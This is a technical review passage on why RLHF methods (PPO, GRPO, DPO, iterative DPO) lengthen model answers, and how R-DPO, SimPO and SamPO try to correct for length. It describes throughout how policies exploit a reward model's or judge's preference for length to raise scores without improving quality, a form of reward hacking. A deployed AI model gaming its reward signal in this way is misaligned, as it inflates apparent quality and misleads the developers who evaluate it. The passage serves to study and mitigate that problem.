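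The researchers augmented the reward model's training data with 25 percent more pairs. In each new pair, a rejected answer to the right prompt is ranked above a preferred answer to a different prompt, which trains the model to favor relevant answers. Its accuracy rose slightly on WebGPT and Stack and stayed at 80 percent on RLCD, while the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55–0.72 to 0.35–0.43. On WebGPT, PPO's answers also became shorter, averaging 139 tokens instead of 230. On Stack, they stayed the same length, though the judge preferred them, and on RLCD they became longer and worse. A weaker correlation therefore doesn't guarantee shorter answers, because PPO can exploit any remaining preference for length.

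Truncation gave the worst results. The researchers kept the half or so of the pairs on which an earlier reward model had little confidence, in case a few easy pairs were making reward models rely on length. Accuracy fell on all three datasets, by more than 10 points on Stack, and the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT only fell from 0.72 to 0.67. Using a larger reward model, based on Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, didn't solve the problem either and raised accuracy only a little.

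### Whether the reward or the optimizer is responsible

These experiments suggest that the reward model is the main cause, but PPO software can also lengthen answers independently of it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the loss by its number of tokens. The published PPO objective does not do this, but popular open-source implementations of PPO do, including TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used.

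Each answer has an advantage, which is positive if it scored better than expected and negative if it scored worse. If two answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 50 tokens and the other 500, dividing by length gives each token of the short answer a push of −0.02 and each token of the long one a push of only −0.002. Training therefore discourages long bad answers less strongly than short ones. It also encourages short good answers more strongly than long ones.

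Liu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so no reward model could favour length. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even when the reward was rising more slowly. When they removed the division by length and by the standard deviation of the rewards, answers grew less and wrong answers were much shorter. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation with a different method, finding that training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone.

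This flaw may have contributed to the 2023 results, but two of Singhal and colleagues' own runs suggest that it was not the main cause. In one, the balanced data for Stack led PPO to shorten its answers. In the other, they trained the reward model on judgments of harmlessness, where a brief refusal often counts as the best answer. The model's scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO did not lengthen the answers. Since the algorithm was the same and only the reward had changed, the growth in the other runs must have depended largely on the reward.

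A short calculation shows why the correlation matters so much to GRPO. Take a group of $G$ answers with lengths $\ell_i$ and advantages $A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/s_r$, where $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of their rewards. If every token carries its answer's advantage, with no division by length, the average push towards length is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\ell_i = \rho\, s_\ell$$

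where $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and length in the group and $s_\ell$ the standard deviation of the lengths. The size of the reward model's bonus for length matters only through this correlation, which even a tiny bonus can make high.

*Cliff* (2026) reaches a similar result for checkable tasks, where GRPO encourages longer answers only when correct answers are already longer than incorrect ones. The paper concludes that the policy cannot exploit length in that setting. This conclusion doesn't apply to learned reward models, which can score a longer answer higher even when it is no more correct.

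Rewards and algorithms can also make answers shorter. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), which trains models to resist flattering their users, a first attempt with GRPO collapsed into very short answers until the researchers imposed a minimum length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that GSPO, a relative of GRPO that weights whole answers instead of single tokens, tends to shorten answers because good answers dominate its updates.

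Long answers can also come from a simple implementation mistake. Huang and colleagues warn against using the same token to mark the end of an answer and to fill empty space in a batch. Training software ignores the filler, so it also ignores the end marker, and the model never learns to stop.

### Newer models and better reward models

Shen and colleagues ran an early replication on Anthropic's HH data and a second dialogue dataset. With ordinary PPO, answers grew by about 35 percent for a policy built on Alpaca, 7 to 8 percent for LLaMA and 2 to 5 percent for BLOOMZ. The reward models' correlations with length would suggest the reverse order, since the correlation was weakest for Alpaca and strongest for BLOOMZ. But those correlations were measured across answers to different prompts, while PPO responds to differences between answers to the same prompt. The starting models also differed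 in how readily they produced longer answers.

Reward models have improved a great deal since 2023, but answers still grow longer during training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* used Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model from 2025, to train Qwen3 models with GRPO. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, the 4-billion-parameter model's answers grew from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens, and its score rose from 66.6 to 85.8. On AlpacaEval, which adjusts for length, its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, but its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. The 8-billion-parameter model's answers roughly doubled in length on both benchmarks, but its AlpacaEval score rose slightly, from 50.2 to 53.5. The two benchmarks also use different prompts, which could account for some of the gap between their results.

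In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) found much less growth in output length with the same reward model. They trained Qwen3-4B and the larger GLM-4.7-Flash with GSPO on 13,000 open-ended prompts. Average length rose by 11 percent for Qwen3-4B and 10 percent for GLM-4.7-Flash.

Part of the difference may arise because the token counts include the reasoning that the models write before answering. Qwen3-4B already produced 3,792 tokens on average before training, so if its reasoning stayed the same length, an increase of 415 tokens could still be a large change in the answer itself. Using GSPO could also have kept length down, if the argument that it tends to shorten answers is right.

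The models' scores rose sharply on creative writing and on difficult chat prompts, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, scores fell from 29.2 to 26.9 for Qwen3-4B and from 53.0 to 40.1 for GLM-4.7-Flash. A policy can therefore get worse at some tasks even when its responses grow only modestly in length.

*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) also needed to control length, and added a penalty to stop excessively long answers on open-ended tasks. The 2023 finding that a policy lengthens its answers to raise its reward model score therefore still holds, though the size of the effect varies widely. The 2 percent share on WebGPT is harder to generalize because it comes from a weak reward model, and a better one gives the policy more ways to earn reward.

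Controlling length no longer has to reduce quality gains as much as it did in 2023. Weng and colleagues cut their models' output by about 30 percent and kept 98 to 102 percent of the average gain in quality. They gave a bonus for brevity only to answers that the reward model already scored above average. Two other ways of controlling length, with the same reward model and similar cuts, kept only 68 to 76 percent of the gain, so a better reward model alone doesn't explain the improvement.

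## Training experiments with DPO, and a comparison with PPO on the same data

Park and colleagues found that DPO lengthens answers even though it gives the policy no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, on HH and Reddit TL;DR, then sampled 256 answers from each policy. These were on average about twice as long as the answers in the training data. The preferred answers in that data were only 5 to 8 percent longer than the rejected ones, so the policy was doing more than copying the length of the preferred answers.

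The researchers tried three values of $\beta$, which controls how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model. Answers were shortest at 0.5, longer at 0.1 and longest at 0.05. However, a model can move further from the reference model without writing longer answers. When Park and colleagues added a length penalty to the DPO loss, models trained with a small $\beta$ gave answers about as short as those from ordinary DPO at 0.5, yet ended further from the reference model.

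### The implicit reward on old and new answers

To find the cause, Park and colleagues examined the implicit reward, the score that a DPO policy assigns to an answer through its own probabilities. This score barely correlated with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of its variance on the policy's own answers. This was true even of policies trained with a length penalty.

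Park and colleagues conclude that in DPO, as in PPO, the reward is unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. A developer who tested DPO's implicit reward only on the preference data would not see this problem.

Part of the correlation is built into the measurement, however. A policy tends to write tokens to which it assigns higher probability than the reference model does. The expected log-ratio at each step is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so the total usually grows with the number of tokens. If it grows by 0.05 per token, a 100-token answer has a log-ratio of 5 and a 200-token answer one of 10. With $\beta=0.1$, their implicit rewards are 0.5 and 1.0, even if the policy has learned nothing except a different vocabulary. This relationship need not hold for answers that the policy did not write. The contrast between old and new answers is therefore weaker evidence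 of a learned preference for length than it looks, and the doubling in length is better evidence.

### How unrated answers gain probability

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) explains how DPO can favour answers that nobody has rated. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. If both log-ratios fall by the same amount, the loss stays the same, but the lost probability has to go to other answers.

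Their simplest example has one prompt and three possible answers. Each of the first two has been preferred to the other once, and nobody has rated the third. If the reference model gives the first two equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy does too. The loss is therefore the same whether the policy gives them 50 percent each or gives them 1 percent each and the unrated answer 98 percent. Real prompts have a vast number of unrated answers, and researchers have often seen the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers fall during DPO training.

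Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small network to choose paths through a tree, using three demonstrations and a single preference. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log-ratios. All three moved substantial probability onto paths that were not in the data. The DPO results varied a lot from run to run, as expected if many policies fit the same preference equally well.

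A second argument concerns the way language models write. The value of the next token depends on everything that might follow it, including continuations that never appear in the data. In this account, a DPO policy behaves as if it had estimated the value of a partial answer $s$ as

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{u(a)/\beta}$$

where $a$ runs over the possible next tokens and $u(a)$ is a token's own reward plus the value of what comes after it. When $\beta$ is large, $V$ is close to the average of $u$ under the reference model. When $\beta$ is small, it approaches the highest $u$, however rare that token is. Suppose the policy wrongly assigns a value of 1 to a token that the reference model picks 1 percent of the time, and 0 to all the others. Then $V$ is 0.03 at $\beta=0.5$ but 0.77 at $\beta=0.05$. The error now affects every earlier choice that could lead to this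 point, a problem known in reinforcement learning as bootstrapping from unseen actions.

This fits Park and colleagues' finding that small values of $\beta$ gave the longest answers, if the overrated choice is to continue instead of stopping. But the theory predicts only that there will be errors on unfamiliar answers, not that they will favour length. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy that has limited capacity or must stay close to the reference model extrapolates from the simplest features that separate preferred answers from rejected ones, such as length. In their experiments with Reddit summaries, length explained more of the implicit reward's variance for a model with 1 billion parameters than for models with 2.8 or 6.9 billion, and more when the policy stayed close to the reference model. These measurements also use the policy's own answers, so they include the built-in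 correlation.

### Why DPO seems to peak early

The original DPO paper reported that win rates on HH stopped improving after a few hundred training steps. Park and colleagues attribute this to length. They trained two policies on HH for two passes through the data at $\beta=0.1$, one with ordinary DPO and one with a length penalty. They then had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset.

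Within the first tenth of the first epoch, the ordinary DPO policy's answers had grown to almost twice the length of the starting model's. Its win rate peaked at that point, while its answer length and KL divergence from the reference model kept rising. The penalized policy's answers hardly grew, and its win rate improved steadily. It finished with a higher win rate than the ordinary policy, answers a little over half as long, and less than 40 percent of the KL divergence.

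Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly benefits from GPT-4's preference for long answers and then fails to learn subtler features. The comparison shows that the early peak on HH is not due to a limit of the data or the model. Their explanation is harder to reconcile with their other result, that the implicit reward barely tracks length on the training pairs, because such a reward can't have learned to rank those pairs mainly by length. Perhaps the growth in length damages the answers in some other way, for instance by moving the policy toward answers on which its implicit reward is inaccurate.

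Length also can't be the whole reason that performance peaks early in training. On Reddit TL;DR, Rafailov and colleagues found that policies with a loose constraint did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse under all three losses, though IPO declined least. When they added Park and colleagues' length penalty to a 2.8-billion-parameter model, win rates still fell once the policy had moved far enough from the reference model, and the penalty may have made the decline worse. The penalized policy had a higher win rate after adjustment for length, but it did worse than ordinary DPO when both stayed close to the reference model.

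### How repeated rounds compound the effect

Developers can also run DPO in rounds. In each round, the policy writes new answers, a judge or reward model turns them into preference pairs, and DPO trains the policy on those pairs. This is possible because the DPO loss doesn't depend on where the answers came from, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out.

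Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used models that had already had one round of DPO, including Zephyr-7B-beta, to label their own answers. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and took the one with the highest implicit reward as the winner and the one with the lowest as the loser. In the first set of new pairs, winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than losers. In UltraFeedback, the dataset used for the earlier DPO round, the gap was about 23 words, or very roughly 140 characters.

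Picking the best and worst of 16 accounts for part of the increase. If rewards are roughly normally distributed and have a correlation of $\rho$ with length, the expected gap is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_w-\ell_l]\approx 3.5\,\rho\,s_\ell$$

where $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the lengths of the winner and loser and $s_\ell$ is the standard deviation of length among answers to the same prompt. With only two answers per prompt, the factor would be 1.1 instead of 3.5. The built-in correlation matters here as well. It may begin as a mere consequence of adding up log-ratios, but once it decides which answers win, the next round trains the policy to write longer answers.

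After each round, Chen and colleagues also replaced the reference model with the latest policy, so the constraint limited how far the policy could move in each round but not in total.

They corrected the labels by subtracting 0.023 per character from the implicit reward. They chose this value to bring the average length gap between winners and losers as close to zero as possible, and it left winners 21 characters shorter on average. The table shows the effect of one round of training on the new pairs alone. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

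| Zephyr-7B-beta | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | not reported | 10.7% | 12.7% |
| After, uncorrected labels | 2,570 | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| After, corrected labels | 2,109 | 19.3% | 18.9% |

Without the correction, the win rate rose by almost 5 points but the length-controlled win rate rose by less than 1, so most of the apparent gain was associated with longer answers. Training on the corrected labels gave better results on both measures.

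More rounds of training can make the problem much worse. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter model trained without a length penalty wrote answers averaging about 5,600 in length by the third round, compared with 2,000 for GPT-4. Some contained meaningless repetition. The length-controlled win rate was 12 percent, far below the ordinary win rate. The study used a separate reward model to score answers, so this kind of growth can happen even when a model doesn't label its own data. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) also finds that models trained on their own samples are more prone to verbosity, and attributes this to length bias in the reward model that selects the pairs.

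*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used the model itself as a third kind of judge, prompting it to grade its own answers. Answers also grew longer over three rounds, but the paper does not determine how much of the measured improvement came from length.

### PPO and DPO on the same three datasets

Singhal and colleagues ran DPO on the same three datasets they had used for PPO, so the answer lengths can be compared directly. The table gives average lengths in tokens and includes their PPO run with a KL coefficient three times as high.

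| Dataset | Before training | PPO | PPO, stronger KL penalty | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 120 | 164 |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 250 | 248 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 97 | 68 |

DPO lengthened answers on every dataset, but less than ordinary PPO did. Its increase was about half of PPO's on WebGPT, four fifths on Stack and a quarter on RLCD.

These results don't establish that DPO is generally less prone to length exploitation. Singhal and colleagues don't report DPO's $\beta$, how long it was trained or its final distance from the reference model. On WebGPT, changing PPO's KL coefficient moved the average length from 230 tokens to 120, and the DPO result falls between the two. On Stack, the limit on generation length left little room for any method to differ. Only on RLCD did DPO produce clearly shorter answers than both PPO runs. The researchers also give no win rates for DPO,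 so we can't compare how much the extra tokens helped.

DPO's implicit reward picked the preferred answer in held-out pairs 57 percent of the time on WebGPT, 62 percent on Stack and 78 percent on RLCD, while the separate reward models reached about 62, 70 and 80 percent. On WebGPT the implicit reward was barely better than always choosing the longer answer, which is right 55.7 percent of the time. So removing the separate reward model did not help DPO learn what people wanted from an answer besides length.

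### Other comparisons

In some experiments neither method lengthened answers. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), which proposes a variant of PPO, reports average lengths of 112.7 tokens for the starting model, 109.0 after PPO and 88.8 after DPO. The DPO model achieved a higher reward than the PPO model and diverged further from the starting model, with a KL divergence of 12.0 per answer compared with 7.0. Its shorter answers are strong evidence that distance from the starting model doesn't by itself determine length.

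*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that DPO shortened answers on Arena-Hard for two starting models. For a model that had only been fine-tuned on example answers, the average length fell from 1,254 tokens to 921, and the win rate rose from 10 to 39 percent. For a finished chat model, the average length fell from 580 tokens to 533, and the win rate rose from 38 to 54 percent. The first model initially won only a tenth of its comparisons, so its long answers may well have been rambling, and if so, DPO could shorten them by removing the rambling. The chat model's result is harder to explain this way. Two other direct methods, CPO and RRHF, made the first model's answers longer.

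*HelpSteer2* (2024) compares PPO and DPO on a dataset with detailed quality ratings. The two policies' answers were almost the same length, averaging 1,497 characters for PPO and 1,532 for DPO. PPO had the higher length-controlled win rate, 33.2 against 30.7 percent, but the standard errors were about 1.4 points each, so the difference could be due to chance. DPO was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard. The dataset's helpfulness ratings have a correlation of 0.94 with its correctness ratings, which may have given both methods a better signal than length to learn from.

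A follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and added REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm that, like PPO, scores the policy's new answers. PPO and REINFORCE each matched or beat every version of DPO on all three benchmarks. REINFORCE raised the reward more than PPO did and made answers much longer than the starting model's. Because the REINFORCE model's length-controlled score was also high, the researchers consider the extra tokens meaningful. That is plausible, and it means a method can lengthen answers more than DPO does and still improve them more.

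Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison of quality in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2 13B with both methods on the same labels from five datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average across 11 benchmarks. Its largest leads were in coding and safety, but it scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. PPO also led by an average of 3.4 points on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, so a simple preference for longer answers is unlikely to explain that lead.

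Ivison and colleagues' comparison is careful, but it doesn't report answer lengths or match how far the two policies moved from the starting model. DPO used a $\beta$ of 0.01 and three passes through the data, while PPO used 0.05 and one pass. Equal $\beta$ values wouldn't have guaranteed equal distances either, because DPO doesn't penalize drift throughout training as PPO does.

### What the methods share and where they differ

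Both methods depend on the preference pairs, and both can turn a slight imbalance in length into much longer answers. Both can also go too far. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the win rates of DPO policies first rose and then fell with distance from the reference model, as the true reward does when a policy overoptimizes a separate reward model. The same formula describes both curves:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

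Here $R$ is the true reward, or the win rate used in its place, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. A quadratic in $d$ fits the DPO results about equally well, so the shared formula shows a similar pattern but doesn't establish a shared mechanism.

A model trained with PPO can also keep improving its score from a model judge while other abilities decline. Ivison and colleagues continued one PPO run for three passes through the prompts. The AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but the score for following precise instructions peaked after half a pass and the mathematics score after one. Early peaks therefore occur with PPO as well as DPO, and their timing depends on the test.

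Unlike standard DPO, PPO scores new answers during training. This lets the policy exploit errors in the reward model, but it also lets developers intervene. Ivison and colleagues, for example, gave a reward of −10 to any answer cut off at the length limit. In standard DPO, unrated answers gain probability as a by-product of fitting the rated pairs, and training does not penalize them for being too long. DPO in rounds is closer to PPO because a judge or reward model scores new answers, and its errors affect the next round.

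This affects how developers can detect the problem. Before running PPO, they can sample several answers to each prompt and check whether the reward model prefers the longer ones. With DPO, the usual training statistics are little help, so developers have to sample answers during training and measure them. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between the implicit reward's accuracy and the quality of the policy's answers when they compared models of the same size, and the DPO loss predicted quality no better.

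Whether PPO or DPO lengthens answers more is still unsettled. PPO lengthened them more in the 2023 experiments, but on WebGPT the order could change with the KL coefficient, and on HelpSteer2 the two methods produced answers of nearly equal length. A fair test would be to train both on the same pairs and compare their answers at the same KL divergence from the same starting model.

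## Training objectives that correct for length: R-DPO, SimPO and related methods

DPO and related methods score an answer by the probability that the policy gives it, and longer answers almost always have lower probabilities. Researchers have tried to remove the effect of length by adding a length term to the loss, averaging the score over tokens, or comparing equal numbers of tokens. These corrections often raise length-controlled win rates, but they don't reliably shorten answers, and averaging sometimes makes them too short.

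### Why summed log-probabilities depend on length

An answer's log-probability is a sum with one term per token, and no term can be above zero. Suppose the losing answer has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and the winning answer has 200 tokens with an average of −0.9. The totals are −100 and −180, so scoring by the sum puts the loser ahead by 80, while scoring by the average puts the winner ahead by 0.1.

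Meng, Xia and Chen (*SimPO*, 2024) argue that training on summed log-probabilities makes the policy overcompensate. In this example, if the loser's probability stays the same, the policy has to raise the winner's average from −0.9 to above −0.5, which raises a typical token's probability from about 0.41 to 0.61. Repeated over many pairs, this can inflate the probability of long text in general. When the winner is the shorter answer, its sum is often higher already, so the policy learns little from the pair. When Meng and colleagues trained a policy on sums, winners shorter than their losers ended up with lower average log-probabilities than those losers.

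DPO's reference model offsets part of this effect. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability for the same answer, and the two models are identical when training starts, so the initial gap of 80 cancels. Another way to see this is to write $s_\theta(y)$ and $s_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for an answer's summed log-probability under the policy and under the reference model. The quantity inside DPO's logistic function, its logit, is then a scaled difference between plain sums minus an offset for each pair:

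$$\beta\,\big[s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)\big]-\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}, \qquad \gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}=\beta\,\big[s_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)-s_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big]$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the offset in the example is −8, exactly what the winner loses by being longer.

But the offset only covers the gap at the start of training, and later changes still add up over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.05, the 200-token winner gains 10 and the 100-token loser gains 5. The margin between them grows by 5 even though the winner's tokens improved no more than the loser's. Longer answers also contribute more terms to each DPO update.

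Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between average log-probability and length on held-out answers. It was 0.82 for a policy trained on summed log-probabilities without a reference model, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for their own method, SimPO, which trains on average log-probabilities. SimPO's correlation was similar to the starting model's, so preference training may have added little to it.

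### Adding a length term: R-DPO

Park and colleagues derived their length penalty for DPO by adding a cost of $\alpha$ per token to the RLHF objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)-\alpha|y|\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The rest follows the derivation of DPO. The best policy is now proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big((r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta\big)$, and solving for the reward gives

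$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)+\alpha|y|$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, $Z(x)$ cancels as before, but the length terms remain. The result is the loss for R-DPO, or length-regularized DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

The length term acts as a penalty even though it has a plus sign. It gives a longer winner a higher score, so length accounts for part of the label and leaves less for the policy to learn. A pair's weight in the gradient is $\sigma$ of minus the logit, so pairs that the loss already counts as correctly ranked have less influence. With $\alpha=0.01$ and two answers with equal implicit rewards, ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.5. R-DPO gives it 0.27 if the winner is 100 tokens longer and 0.73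 if the winner is 100 tokens shorter. The policy therefore learns more from cases where the rater preferred the shorter answer.

The right $\alpha$ depends on how much the answers differ in length. In Reddit TL;DR, where preferred answers are on average 2.7 tokens longer than rejected ones, an $\alpha$ of 0.01 would typically change the logit by about 0.03. Park and colleagues used values of up to 0.5 on this dataset.

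For a given $\beta$, the penalty made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate, which rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on TL;DR. This is a good result because GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour longer answers. When penalized policies with a small $\beta$ produced answers as long as ordinary DPO's at $\beta=0.5$, their win rates were close to 20 points higher on HH and 15 points higher on TL;DR.

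The comparison at matched length gives R-DPO an advantage, because a $\beta$ of 0.5 keeps the ordinary policy close to the reference model and limits everything it can learn. But it does show that raising $\beta$ to control length also blocks useful changes. The experiments used a single small model, so they don't show how well the penalty works for larger ones.

### Averaging over tokens: SimPO

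SimPO removes the reference model and scores each answer by its average log-probability. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $\beta$ only scales the scores, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the winner's score should exceed the loser's. Meng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 and $\gamma$ to 1.6 for one of their models. In the earlier example, the averages differ by 0.1, so the scaled gap is 0.2, and subtracting the margin gives a logit of −1.4. The pair gets a gradient weight of 0.80, compared with 0.45 without the margin, even though the winner is already ahead. To reach the margin, the winner's average log-probability would have to be 0.8 above the loser's.

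SimPO needs less memory than a standard implementation of DPO and trains about 20 percent faster. Its score is also closer to the quantity used in generation, since a policy generates text from its own probabilities and not from their ratio to a reference model's. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the rejected response had a higher average log-probability than the preferred one.

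Meng and colleagues tested SimPO on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in two setups. In the Base setup, they fine-tuned a pretrained model themselves, then trained it on preference pairs from UltraFeedback. In the Instruct setup, they started from a finished chat model, sampled five of its answers to each prompt, and used a reward model, PairRM, to select the best and worst as a preference pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo both to generate the baseline answers and to judge the comparisons.

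| Objective | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO with length normalization | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Removing length normalization hurt SimPO more than removing the margin did. Meng and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to long, repetitive output. The average answer grew from 1,868 to 2,345 characters with Mistral-Base, but with Mistral-Instruct it shrank from 2,193 to 2,067 characters on this benchmark, and the win rate still fell by 13 points. Normalization therefore does more than limit length. Without a reference model, the summed log-probabilities of the two answers differ greatly because of length alone, and the policy has to overcome that difference in every pair before it can learn much about quality.

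DPO already has an offset for that gap, and adding length normalization to it gave mixed results. The win rate rose by almost 6 points on Mistral-Base but fell by 5 points on Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues point out that preferred responses tend to be longer than rejected ones in the UltraFeedback pairs used for Mistral-Base, whereas the two have similar lengths in the pairs for Mistral-Instruct. When lengths are similar, dividing by length may discard useful information without correcting any bias.

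### Answer lengths across the direct methods

The SimPO experiments also compared other direct methods, each tuned separately. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that pushes the gap between winner and loser toward a fixed value. KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad. CPO uses summed log-probabilities without a reference model, and ORPO compares odds based on the average log-probability. Both also train the policy to reproduce the winners. The table gives average answer lengths on AlpacaEval 2, in characters.

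| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 914 | 1,676 | 1,082 | 1,920 |
| DPO | 1,477 | 1,808 | 1,585 | 1,883 |
| IPO | 1,380 | 2,024 | 1,856 | 1,983 |
| KTO | 1,144 | 1,901 | 1,646 | 1,909 |
| CPO | 1,827 | 3,245 | 2,495 | 2,166 |
| ORPO | 1,475 | 2,022 | 1,628 | 1,888 |
| R-DPO | 1,335 | 1,784 | 1,529 | 1,854 |
| SimPO | 1,868 | 2,193 | 1,795 | 1,825 |

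Models trained with CPO gave the longest answers in three of the four settings. This fits the argument about sums, since CPO has neither a reference model nor length normalization. On Mistral-Instruct, CPO's answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's. Its raw win rate there was higher than DPO's (28.8 against 24.9 percent), but its length-controlled win rate was lower (23.8 against 26.8 percent).

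SimPO's answers were 13 to 26 percent longer than DPO's in three settings and 3 percent shorter on Llama-3-Instruct. Meng and colleagues caution in a footnote that the correlation between log-probability and length doesn't fully reflect the length of generated answers, and describe DPO's answers as comparable in length to SimPO's or slightly shorter, which understates the 26 percent gap. SimPO also increased the average answer length of their strongest model, built on Gemma-2-9B, from 1,571 to 1,833 characters, though the model's length-controlled win rate rose from 51.1 to 72.4 percent.

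The SimPO paper concludes that SimPO exploits length very little because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw one. This is true in only three of the four settings. On Mistral-Instruct, the raw rate was higher, at 34.8 percent against 32.1. DPO's length-controlled rate is higher than its raw rate in all four settings, so this comparison can't show that SimPO exploits length less than DPO. SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 4 to 6 points higher than DPO's in every setting, which is better evidence. Its longer answers were apparently also better, if the adjustment for length is right.

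R-DPO had a smaller effect here than in the original experiments. Its answers were 1 to 10 percent shorter than DPO's, and its length-controlled win rates differed from DPO's by −0.6 to +2.3 points. One likely reason is that DPO lengthened answers much less in the two Instruct settings, so the penalty had little to correct.

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, isolated the effect of length normalization by adding parts of different methods to DPO one at a time. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three passes through pairs of its own answers, labeled by a stronger reward model, ArmoRM. Normalization cut the average answer from 2,169 to 1,942 characters and raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.9 to 44.3 percent, while the raw win rate hardly changed. Removing normalization from their final method, which combines several changes, hurt performance more than removing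 any other part. With Mistral-Instruct, by contrast, normalizing DPO made it worse, so the benefit seems to depend on the pairs and the model.

Answers were also longer after more training passes, especially DPO's. After one pass, DPO's answers averaged 1,989 characters and SimPO's 1,730. After three, with settings retuned, the averages were 2,284 and 1,843.

### Comparing equal numbers of tokens: SamPO

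Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, claim that biased labels are not the only reason DPO produces verbose answers. DPO's implicit reward adds up one log-ratio per token, so longer answers contribute more terms. They argue that DPO therefore overestimates the reward gap when the preferred answer is longer and underestimates it when the preferred answer is shorter.

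Their method, SamPO, draws the same number of tokens from each answer. If $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the two lengths, it takes $T_m=\min(T_w,T_l)$ tokens at random from each and uses

$$\Delta_{\text{SamPO}}=\beta\sum_{t\in S_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w^t)}-\beta\sum_{t\in S_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l^t)}$$

where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sampled positions and each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The shorter answer keeps all its tokens. Averaged over the random draws, the result is $\beta T_m$ times the difference between the two average log-ratios, so SamPO is a close relative of length normalization. It differs by giving more weight to pairs in which both answers are long, and by adding some noise.

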